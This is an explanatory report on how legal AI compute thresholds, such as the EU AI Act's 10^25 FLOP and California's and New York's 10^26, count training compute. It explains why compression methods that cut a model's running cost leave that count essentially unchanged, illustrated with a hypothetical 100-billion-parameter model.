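# What legal compute thresholds measure when inference cost can change after training

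## Training, serving and the quantities used to measure them

A compute threshold is a legal rule that subjects an AI model to extra duties once its training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order that President Trump later revoked set it at 10^26. Other rules and proposals use the number of model parameters, hardware capacity or the number of users.

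A developer trains a model once and records the number of operations used. Some months later, its engineers may change the model so that it gives much the same answers at half the running cost. The recorded number stays the same, but the cheaper model can reach more people and run on smaller machines. This raises the question of whether any quantity counted under the law has changed.

Making a model cheaper to run after training changes very little under the best-known legal compute thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code, and found that all three use training compute and none attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a finished model. One common way to make a model cheaper is to store its numbers in fewer bits after training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues,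 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, excludes this step from the definition of training compute it proposes for the Act.

### Work and rate

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed. When a user sends a prompt, the model produces an answer one token at a time, running through its parameters again for each token. This is called inference, or serving when a company does it for users.

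Computation in both training and serving is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures a total, while chip makers state the speed of their hardware as a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s then corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

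Proposed limits on AI apply to both total compute, measured in FLOP, and processing speed, measured in FLOP/s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international agreements, lists one by Miotti that would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and, separately, processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster running continuously at the speed limit would take a little over three years to reach the training limit.

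### The two formulas and an example model

For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a short formula gives the training total without any measurement of hardware. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it from the structure of the model. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so one pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. The sum is 6N per token. For a model trained on D tokens:

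- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference ≈ 2 × N per token

The training formula remains the standard estimate for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it for that reason, and the European Commission (2025) offers it to developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

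Suppose a hypothetical dense model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating each output token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, its weights (the parameters as stored in memory) take up 200 GB.

Training compute can also be calculated from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak FLOP/s and the share of that peak they achieve. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and Erben and colleagues report that training usually achieves 20 to 60 percent of the peak. At 40 percent, the example model needs 8.3 million chip-hours, or three weeks on 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

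The European Commission accepts either method, provided the developer's estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. If a developer reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the European threshold of 10^25.

Serving has no fixed end, so its total compute keeps growing. A 1,000-token answer from the example model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP to generate, one sixty-billionth of the compute used in its training run. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculate a model's lifetime compute as 6N times the training tokens plus 2N times the inference tokens, counting both input and output. The two terms are equal when inference tokens reach three times the training tokens, regardless of model size, which for the example model is 60 trillion tokens. Serving would take more than 16 years to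 reach that total at ten billion tokens a day and two months at a trillion a day.

Developers who expect heavy use therefore have a reason to use more compute in training so that serving takes less, even before any compression. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would save 28 percent of lifetime FLOP. By the two formulas, the smaller model takes about 29 percent more compute to train than the larger one but 55 percent less per token to run. A model can therefore have more training compute than another of equal quality and still take less compute to serve.

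### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas count only the work done with parameters. A transformer also relates each token to the earlier tokens in its context, a step called attention, which takes more work as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because their models had a width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model) far above one twelfth of the context length. If the example model has 80 layers and a width of 10,200, which gives 100 billion parameters, attention adds 6 or 7 percent to the formula's result for training on 8,000-token texts and doubles it at about 122,000 tokens. For inference, *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts twice as much attention work for a token that comes after a long input, so by that count the compute per output token doubles at about 61,000 tokens of context.

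The error has been small in practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 percent of the training on very long ones. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple estimate and 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed count. Kaplan and colleagues state the length condition in terms of the model's width, but the European Commission uses the number of parameters instead, which looks like a mistake. Taken literally, the Commission's condition would permit the short formula for the example model even with contexts of hundreds of billions of tokens.

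Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, so the total parameter count overstates the arithmetic. Counting only the active parameters fixes this. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared 6 × active parameters × tokens with a detailed count and found the ratio close to one at every level of sparsity, for contexts of 2,048 tokens. Memory use does not fall in the same way, because all the experts have to stay loaded and most have to be read when requests are processed in groups. By Erdil's formula, if each token uses one expert in eight, a group of 32 requests will use about 99 percent of the experts on average.

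Compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes sample answers and learns from their scores, also needs its own calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* separately counts the compute used to generate the samples, check them against a reference model and update the model.

### Four kinds of inference cost

"Half the cost to run" may refer to FLOP per token, memory, hardware time or price, and a change in one may not change the others.

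Hardware time shows why. To produce a token, a chip has to read the parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For short texts and a dense model, Erdil gives the chip-seconds per token as the larger of two numbers:

- reading: (bytes per parameter × N) / (batch size × memory bandwidth)
- arithmetic: 2N / (the chip's FLOP/s)

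The batch size is the number of requests that the chip handles together. One reading of the parameters serves the whole batch, so the reading time per token shrinks as the batch grows, while the arithmetic per token stays the same. An H100 reads 3.3 TB per second. For the example model at 16 bits this gives:

| | One request at a time | 303 requests together |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |
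| Memory for the weights | 200 GB | 200 GB |
| Chip time per token | 61 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Chip rental per million tokens, at $2 an hour | $34 | $0.11 |

At a batch of 303, reading and arithmetic take equally long, and larger batches bring no further saving. Real costs are higher because these figures assume peak speeds and leave out the traffic between chips (an H100 holds 80 GB, so the weights need at least three). But the 300-fold gap comes entirely from how many people use the model at once. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) describes the same effect for one matrix, which turns a model's internal values into a choice of token. The matrix's cost per request falls by a factor of about 256 as the batch grows from 1 to 256.

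Storing the weights in one byte each instead of two cuts memory to 100 GB and halves the time for a lone request. The time for the batch of 303 does not fall unless the chip also does its arithmetic in 8 bits, which an H100 can do at twice the speed. FLOP per token stays at 2 × 10^11 throughout if every operation counts equally regardless of precision, as the European Commission counts them for training.

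A FLOP count can therefore be a poor guide to cost. Sardana and colleagues note that chips often achieve 40 to 60 percent of their peak speed in training but as little as 1 percent when generating text. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter model with the usual ratio of training data to parameters needed only 1.3 percent more lifetime FLOP than the lowest-FLOP design, yet cost 36 percent more than the cheapest design of equal quality.

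Price also depends on factors outside the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A provider can also halve its price by accepting a thinner margin, without changing the model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, and a median that fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

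The price of a token also differs from the price of a task. Reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as token prices generally declined.

### Thresholds as proxies

A threshold triggers a duty when a countable quantity passes a set value. Lawmakers choose the quantity as a proxy for something that matters more but is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as such a proxy. They describe it as an "initial filter" that selects models for notification and testing, and say the test results should then guide the precautions. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk, but prefer it to better ones, such as capability tests, because a developer can estimate it before training starts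 and outsiders can check it.

Training compute is usually taken as a proxy for capability. As it increases, error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly, while practical ability rises much less smoothly. Training compute could also be a proxy for scale of use, which matters because a fault in a widely used model does more harm. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with the number of users to catch such models, though nobody knows that number before release. A third possibility is ease of access, meaning how many people have the hardware and money to run the model, whether to do good or harm. Finally, training compute can stand for the developer's resources. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

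Halving inference cost doesn't change the developer's training bill. Capability in any single answer stays the same or drops slightly, but a user with a fixed budget can afford twice as many attempts, and Ansari lists repeated sampling as one way to get more capability from a finished model. Use will probably grow if the saving reaches customers. Access can change abruptly. The example model needs three H100s to hold its weights at 16 bits, but only one at 4 bits, when the weights take 50 GB. Its training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases.

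## What thresholds in law and in current bills count

The example model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 percent above the European threshold and about an eighth of the threshold that American and South Korean lawmakers have chosen. Its developer therefore has extra duties based on training compute in the European Union, but none in California, New York or South Korea. All these rules count operations used in training, but they differ in where they set the threshold, which operations they include and how easily officials can change the threshold.

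| Instrument | Quantity and level | What goes into the count | Work after training | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | All work meant to raise capability before deployment, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | Further training adds; serving does not | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission's indicator for general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Only work that directly contributes to parameter updates | Further training adds; serving does not | Non-binding guidelines |
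| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Material modifications add; serving does not | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Training, on California's model | Serving does not add | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
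| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on technology and risk | Cumulative training compute | Serving does not add | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training, with no list of items | Serving did not add | Revoked January 2025 |
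| US FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations | Adjustable by rule | Commerce Department to write "modification criteria" | Bill, since revised |

### The rules at 10^26

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order required developers to report models above that level to the government but did not list which work counted toward it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same figure and includes in the total both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

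Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, would hardly affect the count whether or not it is a material modification, which lawyers could dispute. Rounding the example model's 100 billion parameters takes about as much arithmetic as generating a few tokens. More careful methods also run sample text through the model, but running a million tokens would add only 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

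SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Lower running costs could raise revenue if cheaper serving attracts enough new customers, or reduce it if the developer passes on the whole saving and demand stays flat. The revenue test applies only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations, so these duties would not cover the developer of the example model, whatever its revenue.

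*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) names New York and Illinois as states where California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree applies to an AI system that meets the threshold only if the system also uses highly advanced technology and poses a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights, so a system could pass 10^26 FLOP and still fall outside the rule.

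Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill as introduced would set developers' duties by their size, with licensed outside auditors for the very largest. An under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules. Trahan has since revised the bill. Other members of Congress have proposed the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law.

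Procedures for changing the threshold also vary. The FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust it by rule, and the South Korean government can amend its decree without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

In the US, Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Chips can do much of a neural network's arithmetic with integers, so a developer who trained a model that way could argue that the integer operations don't count toward the AI Act's threshold. The difference has little practical effect for now because large training runs use floating-point formats.

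### The European definition

The AI Act puts some general-purpose AI models in a class "with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of the EU's official guide to the law, gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. A model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the second paragraph of the article, a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

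Under this structure, a model's classification depends on its capabilities, and compute is evidence of them. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A developer whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but carries the burden of proof. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because the developer must keep assessing and reducing the risk those safeguards address. The duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's case.

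Those duties include testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble defines training. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the compute total includes any work that a developer does before deployment in order to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, the main run on a large body of data; synthetic data generation, in which a model writes text for training; and fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specialised set.

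This wording limits the count by purpose and by time. Compression has a different purpose, cutting cost, and serving comes after deployment. The Act's recital allows future thresholds to take account of measures other than compute, such as how a company will offer the model and how many people it may affect, but Article 51(2) uses neither.

The timing of notification also ties the rule to the training run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Because companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. For the example model, the developer can calculate this from the planned 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens alone, without knowing how much compute each answer will take. The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant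 figures, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe the method.

### The lower line for general-purpose models

The Act sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the Commission supplied an indicator. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the small models it was based on were research projects by non-commercial groups, and so were poor examples of what the Act should cover.

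The compute indicator for general-purpose models is a looser test than the threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets the indicator but is not a general-purpose model. A model trained with less compute than the indicator specifies can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because the preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and training a model of that size on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. Its own examples show that the threshold corresponds only loosely to parameter count. A model with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens falls below it, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, even though running it takes more than six times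 as much arithmetic per token.

The 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models counts only training compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Developers use a wider, cumulative count when they assess whether a model reaches the 10^25 threshold for the systemic-risk class. Compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore count towards 10^25 but not towards 10^23.

### What goes into the European count

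The Commission set out the counting rules in an annex to its 2025 guidelines. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates always counts.

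Suppose the developer of the example model had trained an earlier model of the same size. The earlier model generated 10 trillion tokens of text, and the developer used the best trillion in the new model's 20-trillion-token training set and discarded the rest. The developer then fine-tuned the new model on 50 billion tokens. Evaluations used 500 billion tokens of inference, and failed experiments used 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

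| Work | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Writing 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic text | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded nine tenths |
| Fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Training the earlier model that wrote the text | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Repeating forward passes to save memory | 4 × 10^24 | No |
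| Failed experiments | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Evaluations | 10^23 | No |

The developer's chips performed about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and 1.4 × 10^25 of them count. With no synthetic data or fine-tuning, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25.

The discarded text counts because the developer needed all the samples to select the good ones. Counting only the trillion tokens kept would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth as much. If the synthetic text were public, the compute used to generate it would not count, since developers may be unable to tell such text from other public data. Two models trained on the same text can therefore have different totals, depending on whether that text is public.

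Reinforcement learning seems to fall under the same rule as private synthetic text. The developer generates sample answers privately and trains on them, so the forward passes that produce the answers and the updates to the model should both count. The compute used to train a separate model that scores the answers does not count.

The count leaves out the earlier model's training because of the Commission's exclusion for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. That exclusion covers only the training of the model that supplies the outputs, so the compute used to generate private text still counts. Failed experiments are not counted because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. Evaluations are not counted because they measure capability without adding to it.

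During training, a chip normally keeps intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. Engineers can save memory by discarding these results and repeating forward passes to calculate them again when needed. Repeating every forward pass adds 2N FLOP per token to the usual 6N, an increase of one third. A developer who estimates compute from chip usage has to subtract this extra work. Otherwise, the example model's pre-training will appear to have used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

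Under the Commission's rule on inherited parameters, if a developer merges two models or starts training from another model's parameters, the total includes the compute used to train those parameters. Ansari recounts four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at inference. The rule adds the earlier training compute to the total for the first three, but it has no effect on extra inference because that involves no training.

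Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so the total does not track the cost of training. Pre-training the example model would take about 4.2 million chip-hours in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 8.3 million in 16-bit, if the chips ran at the same share of their peak speed in both formats, but it would still count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The permitted error of 30 percent matters most near the threshold. A reported 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP covers true values up to about 1.21 × 10^25. The developer of the example model could report that estimate in good faith and conclude that the model was below the threshold. Every estimate within the margin exceeds 10^25 only if the true value is above 1.3 × 10^25. The version with synthetic data, at 1.4 × 10^25, is therefore over the threshold under any permitted estimate.

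### Why serving and cheaper running leave the count alone

If the example model serves a trillion tokens a day after release, it uses 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, about six times its pre-training total. None of this compute counts under the European rules, because answering users does not update the parameters or improve the model. Serving does not count toward the American and South Korean thresholds either, because they apply to compute used in training.

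If a developer keeps the answers its model gave customers and trains a new model on them, the answers become private synthetic data. On a literal reading of the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate them then counts toward the new model's total, even though the developer originally used it to serve customers. The Commission does not address this case.

Storing the example model's parameters in 8 bits also leaves the count at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the count includes computation already done and the rules don't provide for subtracting any of it. The count would stay the same even if the cost of running the model fell by 99 percent.

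Compression can slightly raise the total because engineers sometimes follow it with recovery training, a short further run that restores lost quality. This run updates parameters, so it counts under the Commission's general rule. Recovery training on 10 billion tokens would add at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05 percent of the example model's total. If the developer reports two significant figures, recovery training would need about 830 billion tokens to raise the reported total from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

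The Commission's guidelines count training after release, but the law is less clear. Recital 111 refers to work "prior to deployment", which could mean that the count ends when the model first goes on the market. The Commission instead treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, and expects a developer below the threshold to keep monitoring compute throughout that life. Otherwise, a company could release a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and continue training it without ever reaching the threshold. The Court of Justice could still read the recital more narrowly than the Commission does.

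According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, several hundred times the compute used in the recovery training above.

### The review of the European threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act. It must do so ("shall adopt") when a change is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way, so in principle it could supplement training compute with a measure that responds to running cost.

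Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might require changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. But more efficient hardware lets more companies afford large training runs, so 10^25 FLOP no longer distinguishes the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

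Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. France asked the Commission to update it by August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). That summer, the Commission planned to brief member states in September on a possible update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

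The Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, then postponed other parts of the law but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, as the National Law Review noted. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the 10^25 figure and shows no amendment to Article 51.

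Accounts of EU meetings in November 2026 do not mention a revision of the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the subjects on which the Act's independent experts are starting work, including cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The threshold is not on the list. Uuk's (2026) summary of that month's meeting of member states' representatives, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, does not mention it either. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers call for the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report about their compute use.

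If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover the example model, even if compression had made it cheap enough for many more people to use. The Commission could still designate it individually under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users.

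## How compression and factorisation change the cost of running a model

Engineers can make a finished model cheaper to run by changing its weights or the software that serves it. Four methods change the weights. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, pruning removes weights, factorisation replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. Quantising the example model to 4 bits reduces its memory from 200 GB to 50 GB but leaves its FLOP per token unchanged, while factorising it instead can halve both. For the example model, each method needs at most about 4 percent of the original training compute.

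### Quantisation

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. To quantise a model, engineers divide its weights into small groups, often of 128, and give each group a scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.14. Dividing it by 7, the largest positive integer in a signed 4-bit format, gives a scale of 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 times the scale, so it rounds to 3, and the chip later reads it back as 3 × 0.02, or 0.06. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, so a real 4-bit version of the example model would need nearly 52 GB.

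One large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If the largest were 1.4 instead of 0.14, the scale would be 0.2 and the weight of 0.053 would round to zero. *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (2025) describes such weights as a major challenge at 3 bits and below, but reports that existing methods nearly preserve the original performance at 4 bits. Some of these methods round a finished model, using a little sample text to choose the rounding. Others train the model further with rounding applied, so that the weights adapt to it.

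Storing weights in 4 bits, like storing them in 8, reduces the time spent reading them from memory but not the amount of arithmetic, because the chip usually converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying. For the example model, a single request would take 15 milliseconds per token instead of 61, but a batch of 303 requests would run no faster.

### Pruning

Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. Engineers rank them by size, or by size combined with the strength of the inputs they multiply, and set the lowest-ranked to zero. Zeros scattered through a matrix save little time on ordinary hardware, because a chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Storing only the remaining weights does save memory. If half of the example model's weights were pruned, the rest would take 100 GB, plus 12.5 GB for a map of their positions.

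Structured pruning removes whole rows, attention heads or layers. This leaves a smaller dense model that any chip can run faster, but each removed row includes some useful weights. Removing 30 percent of the example model would leave 70 billion parameters, 140 GB of weights and 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

Engineers can combine pruning with quantisation. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) did so on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and reduced its storage more than fivefold. After light fine-tuning, the compressed model was slightly more accurate on average than the original on general-knowledge tests.

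### Low-rank factorisation

A weight matrix W with d rows and d columns turns a list of d values into another list of d values. It has d² parameters, and applying it to one token takes 2d² FLOP. Factorisation replaces it with two thinner matrices, U with d rows and r columns, and V with r rows and d columns:

- approximation: W ≈ U × V
- parameters: d² becomes 2dr
- FLOP per token: 2d² becomes 4dr

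The computer multiplies the input by V, which reduces d values to r, and then by U, which expands them to d again. It must keep the two matrices separate, because multiplying them together would produce a full d × d matrix and undo the saving. Factorisation saves parameters and FLOP only when r is below d/2, or below mn/(m + n) for a matrix with m rows and n columns. With d = 10,000, the original matrix has 100 million parameters. If r = 2,500, U and V have 25 million each, so both parameters and FLOP halve.

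Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to choose U and V. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices of rank one, each weighted by a singular value, σ, that measures how strongly the matrix acts in one direction. Engineers sort these values from largest to smallest and keep the first r, which gives the truncated SVD. Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, start from a classical result, the Eckart–Young theorem. It states that no other matrix W′ of rank r comes closer to W, and gives the remaining error, the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

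- smallest possible error = σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(d)

The error therefore depends entirely on the discarded singular values. At r = 2,500, truncation discards three quarters of the 10,000 singular values. If the values fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the discarded ones account for about 0.02 percent of the sum of the squares. If all the values are equal, the discarded ones account for 75 percent. Some trained matrices are poor candidates for truncation. In *MoBE*, Chen, Ha and colleagues (2025) analysed the experts in several large mixture-of-experts models and found that their effective rank was consistently above the level at which SVD begins to save parameters.

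A small error in the matrix can also cause a large error in the layer's output. A layer's inputs concentrate in certain directions, and plain truncation may discard the ones that matter. When Sinha and Fleuret removed 20 percent of LLaMA-7B's parameters this way, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.68 to about 20,000. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. When they chose the factors to preserve each layer's output on sample text, instead of the matrix itself, perplexity was 7.89.

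Errors also build up, because each compressed layer passes slightly wrong values to the next. Sinha and Fleuret therefore adjust the factors of one block of layers at a time, using 256 samples of text, until the block's output is as close as possible to the original's. This lowered perplexity to 6.89. With 40 percent of the parameters removed, the three perplexities were about 500,000, 13.11 and 8.35. Even after the adjustment, average accuracy on seven reasoning tests was 44 percent, compared with 55 percent for the original and about 31 percent from guessing.

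Recovery training runs the whole compressed model over more text and updates its factors together. *SigmaScale* (2026) describes such fine-tuning as common after compression. Ideally, recovery training would use the data from the original model's later training stages, but an outside company rarely has that data.

Factorisation does not always reduce FLOP. Chen and colleagues' method for mixture-of-experts models splits two of each expert's three matrices into two factors each. One factor belongs to that expert alone, and the other is a weighted mix of "basis" matrices shared with other experts in the layer. In the trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2, the 384 experts in each layer share 128 basis matrices. Sharing saves memory, but the mixed factor is as large as the matrix it replaces, and each active expert must also multiply by its own factor, which is less than half that size. At the settings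 Chen and colleagues used, this raises the number of active parameters in the expert layers by up to a third. They offset the increase by sending each token through six experts instead of eight.

A follow-up, *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression* (2026), also factorises the shared matrices, so more of them fit in the same memory.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's parameters to match those probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than the correct token alone because they also show which alternatives were plausible. A developer who can see only the teacher's answers can train the student on those instead.

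The student can have any size or design, so the developer can make the memory and FLOP needed to run it as low as they choose. Distillation usually needs far more training than the other methods. If a student with 50 billion parameters learned from the example model on a trillion tokens, its own training would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the teacher's forward passes would take another 2 × 10^23.

Distillation can also serve as recovery training, in which the compressed model is trained to imitate the original. *SigmaScale* cites evidence that this restores quality better than ordinary fine-tuning.

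### The example model after each change

The table shows each method applied to the example model, assuming a million tokens of sample text for quantisation and 10 billion tokens of recovery training after structured pruning or factorisation.

| Version | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | FLOP per token | Added training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 billion | 16 | 200 GB | 2 × 10^11 | none |
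| Quantised to 8 bits | 100 billion | 8 | 100 GB | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 100 billion | 4 | 50 GB | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Half the weights set to zero | 50 billion non-zero | 16, plus a 1-bit map | 112.5 GB | 2 × 10^11, or 10^11 if the chip can skip zeros | almost none |
| 30 percent removed in whole structures | 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 1.4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Factorised with r = d/4 | 50 billion | 16 | 100 GB | 10^11 | 3 × 10^21 |
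| Factorised, then quantised to 4 bits | 50 billion | 4 | 25 GB | 10^11 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Distilled into a smaller student | 50 billion | 16 | 100 GB | 10^11 | 5 × 10^23, including the teacher's work |
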